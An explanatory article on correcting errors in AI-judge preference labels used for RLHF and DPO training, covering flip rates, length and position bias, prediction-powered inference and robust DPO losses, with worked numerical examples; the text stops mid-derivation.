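# Correcting AI-judge preference labels with small human-checked sets

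## What is an AI preference label, and how can it be wrong?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like it more likely. The labellers were originally people, but increasingly another language model does the job because it is fast and very cheap. Some of that model's mistakes are systematic, and training passes them on to the model being trained. One remedy is to have people label a small share of the same comparisons, use their labels to measure where the labelling model goes wrong, and correct the training accordingly.

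### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them labeled "better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The label is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that both responses in a pair may be wrong and a model can still learn from a good label. Developers accept such limited information because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

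Training needs some assumption about how labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so preference labels provide information only about the difference between scores.

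The older way to use this is to train a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If y⁺ is the response labelled "better" and y⁻ is the other, training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model developers ultimately want to improve, towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start of this stage. With human labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

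Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward, the best policy under the penalised objective is the reference model π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy π:

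r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on x

Since only differences in score matter, the last term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the average of this over all pairs. Each step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, and the step is larger the more the policy's implied scores contradict the label. This weighting helps correct the policy's mistakes when the labels are right, but it also gives wrong labels more influence on pairs the policy has already learned. For example, if the policy already scores the better answer two points higher, a correct label has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, while a reversed label has a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, which is about seven times as large.

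### Why AI judges took over much of the labelling

The practice, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), began at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a language model a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one, then recorded the probability the model gave each letter. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness before training a reward model. They wanted supervision to keep up with more capable systems, and they wanted to change the objective without collecting new labels each time. A year later, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared RLAIF with human labelling for summarising Reddit posts. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels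 to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time. They split evenly between the two policies.

Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that AI feedback has since become the default. He estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label less than one cent. But leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert adds that nobody outside those laboratories knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

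The models that do this labelling are called AI judges, and their accuracy varies by task. Lee and colleagues found that theirs, from Google's PaLM 2 family, matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs and on roughly 67% to 72% of dialogue pairs, depending on the prompt. People labelling the same kind of summaries agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, but comparing that with the judge's 78% favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was confident. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found much more uneven accuracy with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. They had people check 500 random pairs in each main category of prompt. The judge was right on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last being no better than choosing at random. Both judges are several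 generations old, and Lambert describes today's frontier models as already trained heavily for judging, so these figures are a better guide to how much accuracy varies between tasks than to how accurate judges are now.

### Random flips, systematic bias and contested pairs

An accuracy figure lumps together errors that have quite different effects on training.

Some errors are random. A judge asked repeatedly about the South African president might pick the Ramaphosa answer nineteen times in twenty and the Zuma answer once, because its text generation is partly random. If the dataset happens to record the Zuma choice, that label is a random flip. Nothing about the two responses caused it, and it could as easily have happened on another pair. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that the judge's label is the reverse of the correct one.

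Other errors depend on what the responses look like. For example, one response to "What is 15% of 80?" might give the correct answer, 12, while another lays out four tidy steps and arrives at 14. A judge that favors detail will label the second as better, and will make the same kind of error on similar problems. This is systematic bias. Li and colleagues report this pattern on problems with a right answer, where their judge tended to give higher scores to detailed and stylish responses than to correct ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests that found biases towards longer responses, whichever response comes first, and responses from models similar to the judge.

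Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. Lee and colleagues, who found it worst in small judges, showed the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Shuffling the order alone also helps a lot, because a bias towards the first response then favours no particular kind of response and behaves much like random flipping. It becomes a serious bias if one model's responses always come first. Reordering doesn't reduce a preference for length or for the judge's own style, because these are properties of the text.

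People also disagree about some pairs. Lambert prints two short poems about a goldfish by the same model, which was told to start each sentence of one poem with the letter g. He thinks that poem is the better one. A reader who had asked only for a poem about a goldfish, and who finds alliteration tiresome, might well choose the other, and it is hard to see how that would be a mistake. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". If people split 60 to 40 over the poems, a judge that sides with the minority has not made the same kind of error as when it picks the wrong value for 15% of 80.

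Liu and colleagues treat such contested pairs as a question of whether training should aim at everyone's average preference, a particular group's, or each individual user's. More data will not settle this question. The Bradley–Terry model converts a 60–40 split into a score gap of 0.4 whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions.

### Why more AI labels cure one error and not the other

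At under a cent a label, the obvious response to a noisy judge is to buy more labels. Against random flips this works. Consider a large group of similar pairs, each with a concise response and a padded one, and let p be the share of pairs on which people prefer the concise response. If the judge shares their preferences but its labels flip at random with probability ε, the concise response wins in its labels with probability

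½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With p = 80% and ε = 20%, that comes to 68%. The preference is now closer to an even split but still on the correct side of 50%, as it will be for any ε below 50%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with a hundred labels and half a point with ten thousand, so the correct ordering becomes clear with enough labels. More labels do not remove the shrinkage, which leaves the fitted scores too close together, but knowing the flip rate is enough to correct it.

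If the judge is biased toward longer answers, the concise response might win only 40% of the time in its labels. A hundred labels would then give an estimate of 40%, give or take 5 points, and ten thousand would give 40%, give or take half a point. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias. In Bradley–Terry terms, the judge's labels follow r(x, y) + b × length(y), where b is the strength of the bias, and a reward model trained on them converges on that whole sum. Labels from another source are needed to tell whether the judge overrates length or longer answers really are better.

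Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback, that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels the reverse. If that is roughly right, the errors which remain in a large AI-labelled dataset are mostly of the sort that size does not help with. One result of Lee and colleagues points the same way. They sampled several written rationales from the judge for each pair and averaged its verdicts, which ought to help if the errors are mostly accidents, and agreement with people went down. (This is weak evidence, since sampling may also have produced worse rationales.)

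A policy trained on the judge's labels can learn the judge's bias. After Li and colleagues trained a policy on their judge's uncorrected labels, people more often preferred its responses to the old ones, mainly for their style. But the share of responses that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to losses in correctness and truthfulness. That is only eleven responses on a test set of 240 prompts, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though a drop is what one would expect from a judge that rewards presentation.

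### A pool of 100,000 labels and 500 human checks

Suppose an AI judge labels a pool of 100,000 preference pairs. The developers draw 500 of these pairs at random and have people label them too. These 500 pairs are the human-checked set. The judge's label matches the human label on 380 of them and differs on the other 120 (24%).

The proportions are realistic given the prices. By Lambert's estimates, the judge's labels cost less than $1,000 in total and the 500 human labels cost between $500 and $5,000, while having people label the entire pool would cost at least $100,000. Because the pairs are drawn at random, the 500 can represent the rest of the pool. If the 24% holds throughout, about 24,000 labels in the pool conflict with what people would have chosen. How precisely 500 checks can estimate that figure is a separate question.

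The simplest use of the checks would be to overwrite the judge's label wherever people disagreed with it. That corrects 120 labels and leaves nearly all of the 24,000 unchanged. Xia and colleagues point out that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not usually remove the bias. The checks are more useful as evidence about the judge, but the count of 120 is not enough for this. Those disagreements could come from flipped labels spread evenly across the sample, from a judge that errs almost only when one response is much longer, or from pairs on which any group of people would disagree.

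It also matters who did the checking. "Human-checked" can mean one crowd worker's opinion, a vote among several annotators, or an expert's judgment. For a vote, Li and colleagues budgeted 6.3 yuan per pair for three annotators. Lee and colleagues say that in fields such as medicine and law, trained experts working to strict policies should be the gold standard.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that crowd workers each find it 85% of the time, independently. Two workers would then agree on about 75% of pairs, in line with the 73% to 77% reported for summaries. A flawless judge would disagree with a single worker on about 75 of the 500 pairs. A majority of three workers would be wrong on only about 6% of pairs, so the flawless judge would disagree with it on about 30. Voting helps less when the workers share a bias, and Lambert lists several biases that appear in human labels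 too, including a preference for long answers and for flattery.

Human labels also depend on the instructions given to the labellers. Anthropic's crowd workers were at first told to choose the more harmless response, so they rewarded flat refusals. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers that when two responses were equally harmless, they should choose the one that engaged with the question and explained its objections. Equally conscientious people could therefore give opposite labels to the same pair, a refusal and a careful explanation, under the two sets of instructions. Treating the human label as correct is thus an assumption, and a less safe one when the checkers cannot judge the answers well. Correction methods rely on this assumption, and at most they can recover the checkers' judgement under the instructions they had.

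## How well do a few hundred human checks measure a judge's errors?

If the human labels are right and the judge disagrees with them on 120 of 500 checked pairs, the judge's estimated flip rate is 24%. Another random draw of 500 pairs would give a slightly different count. The standard error of a proportion ε measured on n pairs is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), which here is √(0.24 × 0.76/500), or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, giving 24% plus or minus 3.7 points, or between 20,300 and 27,700 wrong labels in the pool of 100,000.

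The size of the pool does not appear in that formula, so 500 random checks would measure the error rate in a pool of ten million labels just as precisely. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks. Halving it takes 2,000 checks, and a margin of one point takes about 7,000, which would cost $7,000 to $70,000 at Lambert's prices. Whether 3.7 points is good enough depends on the use. For example, correcting for the shrinkage that random flips cause requires dividing by 1 − 2ε, which means multiplying by between 1.7 and 2.2, depending on where ε falls in the interval.

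The interval is valid only if the developers drew the checks at random and did not use them to design the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against reading the disagreements, rewording the judge's prompt and then measuring agreement on the same pairs. The new prompt will suit those pairs better than the rest of the pool, so the measured flip rate will be too low. Developers therefore need a separate set of human labels for tuning the prompt.

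### One rate can conceal two

Suppose the judge chose the longer response in 350 of the 500 pairs, and people disagreed with it on 105 of these, or 30%. It chose the shorter response in the other 150 pairs, and people disagreed on 15 of these, or 10%. The total is still 120 disagreements, or 24%. But people preferred the longer response in only 260 pairs (52%), while the judge chose it in 70%. If the judge had instead flipped people's choices at random 24% of the time, it would have chosen the longer response in about 51% of pairs.

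Five hundred checks are enough to detect this bias towards length. Each of the two rates has a margin of 4.8 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Error rates in small subgroups are harder to measure. A subgroup of 50 pairs, such as those about programming, has a margin of 12 points, so 12 wrong labels out of 50 are compatible with any flip rate from 12% to 36%. The rates in two subgroups of that size must differ by about 17 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A developer who examines twenty subgroups should also expect about one to look unusual even if the judge is equally reliable on all of them. Picking two or three features in advance, such as length and which model wrote the response, is safer than searching the 120 disagreements for patterns.

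Shuffling the order of the responses makes position bias behave much like random flips, and it also leaves fewer error rates to measure. Suppose the judge errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 38% when it comes second. Describing its errors takes two rates. If a coin toss decides the order, the better response comes first half the time, regardless of its content. Every pair then has the same chance of a wrong label, ½ × 10% + ½ × 38% = 24%, so one rate is enough. Asking about each pair in both orders balances the positions exactly and shows where position decided the answer.

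*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) used this second approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model and ten human experts compared 200 pairs of crystals by looking at diagrams of their electrons' energies. The researchers counted a pair as undecided when swapping the order of the two crystals changed the model's answer. On the 172 pairs where the model was consistent and the experts had a clear majority, the model agreed with the majority 80% of the time.

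Reordering the responses does not remove a judge's preference for one model's style. Describing this preference still takes two error rates, because the judge errs more often when the other model's response is better.

### When the people are wrong too

So far every disagreement has counted as the judge's mistake. If the judge is wrong on a fraction e₁ of pairs, people are wrong on a fraction e₂, and the errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

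disagreement = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

If a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and people are wrong on 10%, they will disagree on 13.5% + 8.5% = 22% of pairs. Using 22% as the flip rate would overstate the judge's errors by almost half.

The formula can also be solved for the judge's flip rate, which is (disagreement − e₂)/(1 − 2e₂). If the people who made the 500 checks are wrong 10% of the time, the 24% disagreement implies a flip rate of 17.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. If they are wrong 15% of the time, it implies 13%. This changes the size of the correction, because undoing the shrinkage takes a factor of 1.9 at a flip rate of 24% but only 1.5 at 17.5%.

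To estimate the human error rate, e₂, the developers can have a second person label some of the same pairs. If each person independently makes errors on 10% of pairs, the two will disagree on 18% of them on average. Labeling a hundred pairs twice would only narrow the estimate of e₂ to between about 6% and 15%, but that is better than assuming it is zero.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the judge's errors are independent of people's. If people are wrong on 10% of pairs, and the judge makes all the same mistakes plus others that bring its error rate to 15%, they will disagree on only 5% of pairs. The disagreement rate then understates the flip rate by a factor of three. This could happen if, for instance, both tend to favor longer responses.

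The crystal study shows how far people's choices can depart from independence. Okabe and colleagues had a numerical score for the property their experts were judging, and counted each expert's departures from it as errors. In 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two disagreed less often than the formula predicts. Difficulty explains part of this, since all the experts are more likely to err on close comparisons. But even after the researchers grouped the comparisons by how far apart the scores were, disagreement remained 7.5 points below the prediction. Simulated experts who shared only the difficulty of the comparisons produced a gap of 3.6 points. The researchers concluded that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked. That made the experts more credible than the score in this study, but the same pattern between a judge and its checkers could equally come from a shared bias, and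 we can't tell which from the labels alone.

### Two ways to correct a win rate

Besides labelling training data, AI judges estimate win rates, such as the share of prompts on which people would prefer model A's response to model B's. A win rate is the simplest thing to correct with human checks because it is a single average. It needs correcting even when the judge seems to agree well with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure that adjusts for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Tests on the judge's raw labels still found a difference between equally good groups about 37% of the time, when the error rate should have been 5%.

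Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer A, and p the share on which the judge does. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it picks A when people prefer A. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it picks B when people prefer B. The judge's votes for A include the ones it gets right and the ones it should have given to B:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

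θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for AI judges. In its example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives a raw win rate that is too high when the true win rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does without the two error rates. It takes the judge's win rate on the pool and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-checked set:

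θ = (judge's win rate on the pool) − (judge's win rate on the checks − people's win rate on the checks)

Suppose people prefer A in 250 of the 500 checked pairs and the judge picks A in 300. In the 120 disagreements, the judge wrongly picks A 85 times and B 35 times, so its sensitivity is 86% and its specificity 66%. On the whole pool, the judge picks A 62% of the time. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives (0.62 + 0.66 − 1)/0.52, or 53.8%. PPI gives 62% − (60% − 50%), or 52%. The human labels alone give 50%.

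These answers differ because of how each method treats the two-point gap between the judge's win rate on the checks (60%) and on the pool (62%). All three have the same form:

θ = people's win rate on the checks + λ × (judge's win rate on the pool − judge's win rate on the checks)

Using the human labels alone corresponds to λ = 0, and PPI corresponds to λ = 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the sensitivity–specificity correction corresponds to λ = 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), which is 1.92 here. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

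If the checks are a random sample of the pool, the two-point gap arose because the sample happened to include slightly too few pairs on which the judge picks A. People prefer A on 72% of the pairs where the judge picks A and on 17.5% of the pairs where it picks B. Replacing a pair where the judge picks B with one where it picks A should therefore add about 0.54 of a human preference to A's total. PPI++ accordingly sets λ near 0.54, which gives an estimate of 51.1%.

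A weight of 1.92 would make sense if the checks came from an older dataset in which A really did win less often. The gap would then reflect a true difference that the judge's errors had shrunk by almost half, and dividing by 0.52 would restore it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated this case with a true win rate of 50% and human-checked sets in which the true rate ranged from 25% to 75%. The sensitivity–specificity correction remained unbiased, but PPI did not. With their 90% and 70% judge and a human-checked set whose true rate is 25%, PPI would give an average of 40%. The sensitivity–specificity correction is robust to this difference only if the judge has the same error rates in both datasets.

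No choice of λ corrects for the checkers' own mistakes. If people err at random on 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 70% becomes 66% in their labels, and all of these methods then estimate 66%.

### What the judge adds to 500 checks

How much these corrections gain from the pool depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Code each label as +1 for model A and −1 for model B. If each model wins half the time in both sets of labels, the correlation is simply the average product of the two labels. That product is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so with flips equally common in both directions the correlation is

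ρ = (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε = 0.52

The judge's label therefore accounts for 27% of the variance in the human label (ρ² = 0.27). With an unlimited pool and the best λ, PPI++ removes that share of the sampling variance. The 500 checks then give the same precision as 500/(1 − 0.27), or about 685, checks without a judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method and proved that, for random checks, PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, which in turn is more precise than the sensitivity–specificity correction. Their formulas give these results for the example:

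| Method | λ | 95% margin on the win rate | Equivalent number of human-only checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 0 | ±4.4 points | 500 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | ±3.7 points | 685 |
| PPI | 1 | ±4.3 points | 521 |
| Sensitivity–specificity | 1.92 | ±7.2 points | 185 |

A judge that is right 76% of the time is thus worth at most 185 extra human labels. With the sensitivity–specificity correction, it does worse than human labels alone. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues, that correction beats human labels alone in a balanced comparison only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time. They tested seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. None met that threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

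Most of the pool adds almost nothing to this estimate. For n checks and N pairs in total, Arawjo gives the effective number of checks as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)). With 500 checks, the full 100,000 labels raise the effective number to 684, but 5,000 labels would raise it to 661. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same levelling off when estimating how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as having 48 human-labelled queries. Increasing the judged queries from 3,000 to 60,000 made almost no further difference.

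Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4, and not worth using when it is below about 0.2. For balanced labels, these thresholds correspond to flip rates of about 18% and 28%. The example judge, at 24%, falls in between. Its value is also uncertain, because the interval for its flip rate, 20.3% to 27.7%, corresponds to a range of 623 to 773 effective checks.

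The figure of 685 applies to estimating an average and doesn't predict how well a policy will train. In the balanced case, the judge's raw win rate is already correct because the flips in each direction cancel. But 24,000 of the labels are still wrong, and training uses each of them. A policy also has to learn what people prefer on many kinds of prompt, and 500 checks are too few to measure the judge's errors on each kind. Corrected training losses have to deal with both problems.

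### Where the corrections fail

With very few checks, the estimated error rates become unreliable. This affects the sensitivity–specificity correction most because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is barely better than chance. Small errors in that number then cause large errors in the corrected estimate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with judges that were right 60% of the time, the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 human labels, the corrected estimate was also noticeably biased.

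They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each matchup had 414 to 494 votes. They used a random tenth of these as the human-checked set and repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and matchup, the 90% interval around the judge's raw win rate essentially never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the sensitivity–specificity correction.

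PPI++ clearly beats the other corrections here, but not the ordinary formula without the judge, which gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide from the same 41 to 49 human labels. This is unsurprising, given that ρ² was about 0.2 for the best of these judges and far lower for the worst. GPT-5.2 is a recent model, so outdated judges can't explain the result. Votes on a public website are probably noisy, which would lower the correlation for any judge.

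Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for PPI and advises at least 30. Perfect agreement on a small set is especially misleading, because PPI then treats the judge as error-free. A judge that matches all 30 human labels could still have a flip rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to the checks, one for each direction of error, so that the calculation allows for some disagreement.

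Another way to handle scarce labels is to accept a little bias in return for less variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates and the quantity of interest together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human checks. They report a mean squared error up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that divides the data by the judge's confidence, to allow different error rates on easy and hard cases, does up to 30% better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

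A larger human-checked set doesn't help if it comes from a different model than the one being assessed, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two. Fiedler tested reusing one measurement of sensitivity and specificity across models, with two judges that marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect on a standard exam benchmark. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction amplified the effect of that difference. PPI++ with separate checks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value. The judges marked single answers rather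 than preference pairs, but the algebra is the same. Error rates may also shift when a policy changes during training.

### Estimating the flip rate without trusted labels

Okabe and colleagues also estimated a flip rate from noisy comparisons alone. They fitted a score to each crystal from the experts' votes, and assumed that a recorded vote favours the first crystal with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(difference in scores)

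When the scores are far apart, this probability levels off at 1 − ε, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model alone it would approach 1. Votes that go against a large difference in scores are therefore evidence of flips. To avoid fitting the scores to the mistakes, the researchers estimated ε on comparisons they had not used to fit the scores.

The method needs several assumptions that human checks do not. Flips must be independent and equally likely in both directions. The flip rate, ε, must be below 50%, because reversing all the scores and replacing ε with 1 − ε would fit the data equally well. Enough pairs must have a clear winner, because two equally good options split evenly at any flip rate. The Bradley–Terry curve must also be about right, or the method will count its misfit as flips.

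When these assumptions hold, the estimates are reasonable but not precise. The researchers took 2,714 comparisons labelled by their numerical score and reversed 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels at random. The method estimated flip rates of 1.6%, 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%, respectively. When they replaced the difference in scores with a cruder approximation common for image-generating models, it estimated 21% even with no labels reversed. For the experts' 3,504 votes, the method estimated a flip rate of 5%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. If 500 trusted checks showed the same 5% rate, the margin of error would be plus or minus 1.9 points.

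The larger difference is what the two approaches count as an error. About 21% of the experts' votes contradicted the numerical score, yet the fitted flip rate was 5%, because the fitted scores incorporated whatever the experts consistently preferred. That suited a study of expert taste, but for an AI judge it would hide the errors that matter most. If a judge always chose the longer response, a score based on length would explain its labels perfectly, and the fitted flip rate would be close to zero. If people preferred the longer response only half the time, human checkers would find about half of those labels wrong.

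## How is a flip rate built into the training loss?

DPO training on the pool treats all 100,000 of the judge's labels as correct, including the roughly 24,000 that conflict with what people would choose. If the errors are random flips at a known rate, developers can change the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived such a loss in *Provably Robust DPO* and called the method robust DPO (rDPO).

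It computes the DPO loss L twice for each pair, once with the judge's label and once with that label reversed, and combines the two:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) L(observed label) − ε L(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.24 the weights are 1.46 and −0.46. To check that this recovers the loss on clean labels, let A be the loss on a pair's correct label and B the loss on the wrong one. The judge gives the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the expected rDPO loss is

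{ (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε[(1 − ε)B − εA] } / (1 − 2ε)

= [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] A / (1 − 2ε) = A

The terms in B cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. For example, if the judge mislabels 24% of pairs and the policy scores the better response two points higher, the DPO loss on the correct label is 0.13. The rDPO loss is −0.80 when the judge's label is correct and 3.05 when it is wrong, which also averages 0.13 over the judge's labels. The DPO loss on the same labels would average 0.61.

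The derivation doesn't rely on anything specific to DPO, so it works equally well for a reward model. Developers only need to replace the policy's implied scores with the reward model's scores.

### Label smoothing and the flip likelihood

An older remedy adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(observed label) + ε L(reversed label)

This is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). Its formula looks so much like rDPO's that the two are easy to confuse, and at least one later paper prints the smoothing loss under the name rDPO. The two losses have opposite effects. Suppose 90% of people prefer one response to another. Flips at a rate of 24% reduce this to 71% in the judge's labels, and DPO fits the 71%. Smoothing at the same rate mixes each label with its reverse, which lowers the figure further, to 61%.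 The rDPO loss restores it to 90%. Smoothing can still be useful for preventing extreme scores.

Another approach puts the flip into the probability model. If h is the policy's score for the labelled response minus its score for the other one, the judge's label has probability

(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. The statistician J. B. Copas proposed this likelihood in 1988 for yes-or-no data with some wrong entries. It is the same formula that Okabe and colleagues fitted to their crystal votes, except that here the developers already know ε.

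The table compares the four losses at ε = 0.24, for similar pairs in which the better response truly leads by two points and the policy's scores already show that lead. The weights show how strongly each label pushes up the score of the response it favours.

| Loss | Weight if the label agrees with the policy | Weight if it contradicts the policy | Lead at which training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
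| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| cDPO | −0.12 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| rDPO | 0.58 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Copas likelihood | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.00 |

With a two-point lead, 88% of people prefer the better response, and the judge labels it as better 70% of the time. Under rDPO, 70% of the labels push the lead up with a weight of 0.58 and 30% push it down with a weight of 1.34, so the two effects cancel. The effects also cancel under the Copas weights, but those weights are much smaller, because a label that strongly contradicts the policy is probably a flip and so has little influence. However, correct labels also have little influence when the policy is confidently wrong.

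### Why random flips leave the order intact

As in the earlier example of concise and padded responses, random flips pull preferences towards 50% without reversing them. At ε = 0.24, preferences of 60%, 90% and 99% become 55%, 71% and 75%. The corresponding score gaps shrink from 0.4, 2.2 and 4.6 to 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, but stay in the same order. With enough labels, a model that fits each preference freely would therefore rank responses correctly without correction.

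rDPO can add only so much because the best policy depends on the scores only through r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A flip rate of 24% roughly halves the score gaps in close comparisons. Developers could undo much of that by halving β, which they usually tune anyway. The match isn't exact because large gaps shrink by more than half.

rDPO can make systematic bias worse. The earlier judge favours length, so a concise response that 80% of people prefer wins only 40% of its labels. If developers apply rDPO with ε = 0.24, the fitted preference becomes (0.40 − 0.24)/0.52, or 31%. The correction assumes that flips have pulled every preference towards 50%, so it pushes this one further below 50% and further from the true 80%.

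Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated both kinds of error. They gave each comparison 10 or 50 numerical features, made the true score gap a weighted sum of these, and asked each method to recover the weights. They measured the angle between the estimated and true weights, which reflects only errors in direction, and the relative error, which also reflects errors in scale. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, rDPO cut the average relative error from DPO's 0.63 to 0.41, but both methods were 22 degrees off. In another test, where flips were more common at high values of a feature irrelevant to the true preference and the features had skewed distributions, both methods were 34 degrees off. Training on the correct labels was 9 degrees off in each test.

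### What the correction costs

The rDPO loss is right on average but noisier on each pair. At ε = 0.24 the gap between the loss on a correct label and the loss on a flipped one is 1.92 times as wide as under DPO, since the correction divides by 0.52. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's parameters. With n pairs and d parameters, it is at most of the order of

[ 1 / (1 − 2ε) ] × √(d/n)

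To get the same guarantee as with clean labels, developers need 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 3.7 times as many at ε = 0.24. The pool of 100,000 is therefore worth about 27,000 correct labels. This is a rough guide to a real training run, because the simple form of the bound assumes that ε is known, that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the starting policy's responses cover those features well. For a full neural network, the bound includes another term that doesn't vanish as the data grow.

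The loss also has no floor. The DPO losses for a label and its reverse differ by exactly h, the score lead of the labelled response, so the corrected loss can be rewritten as

rDPO loss = L(observed label) − [ ε / (1 − 2ε) ] × h

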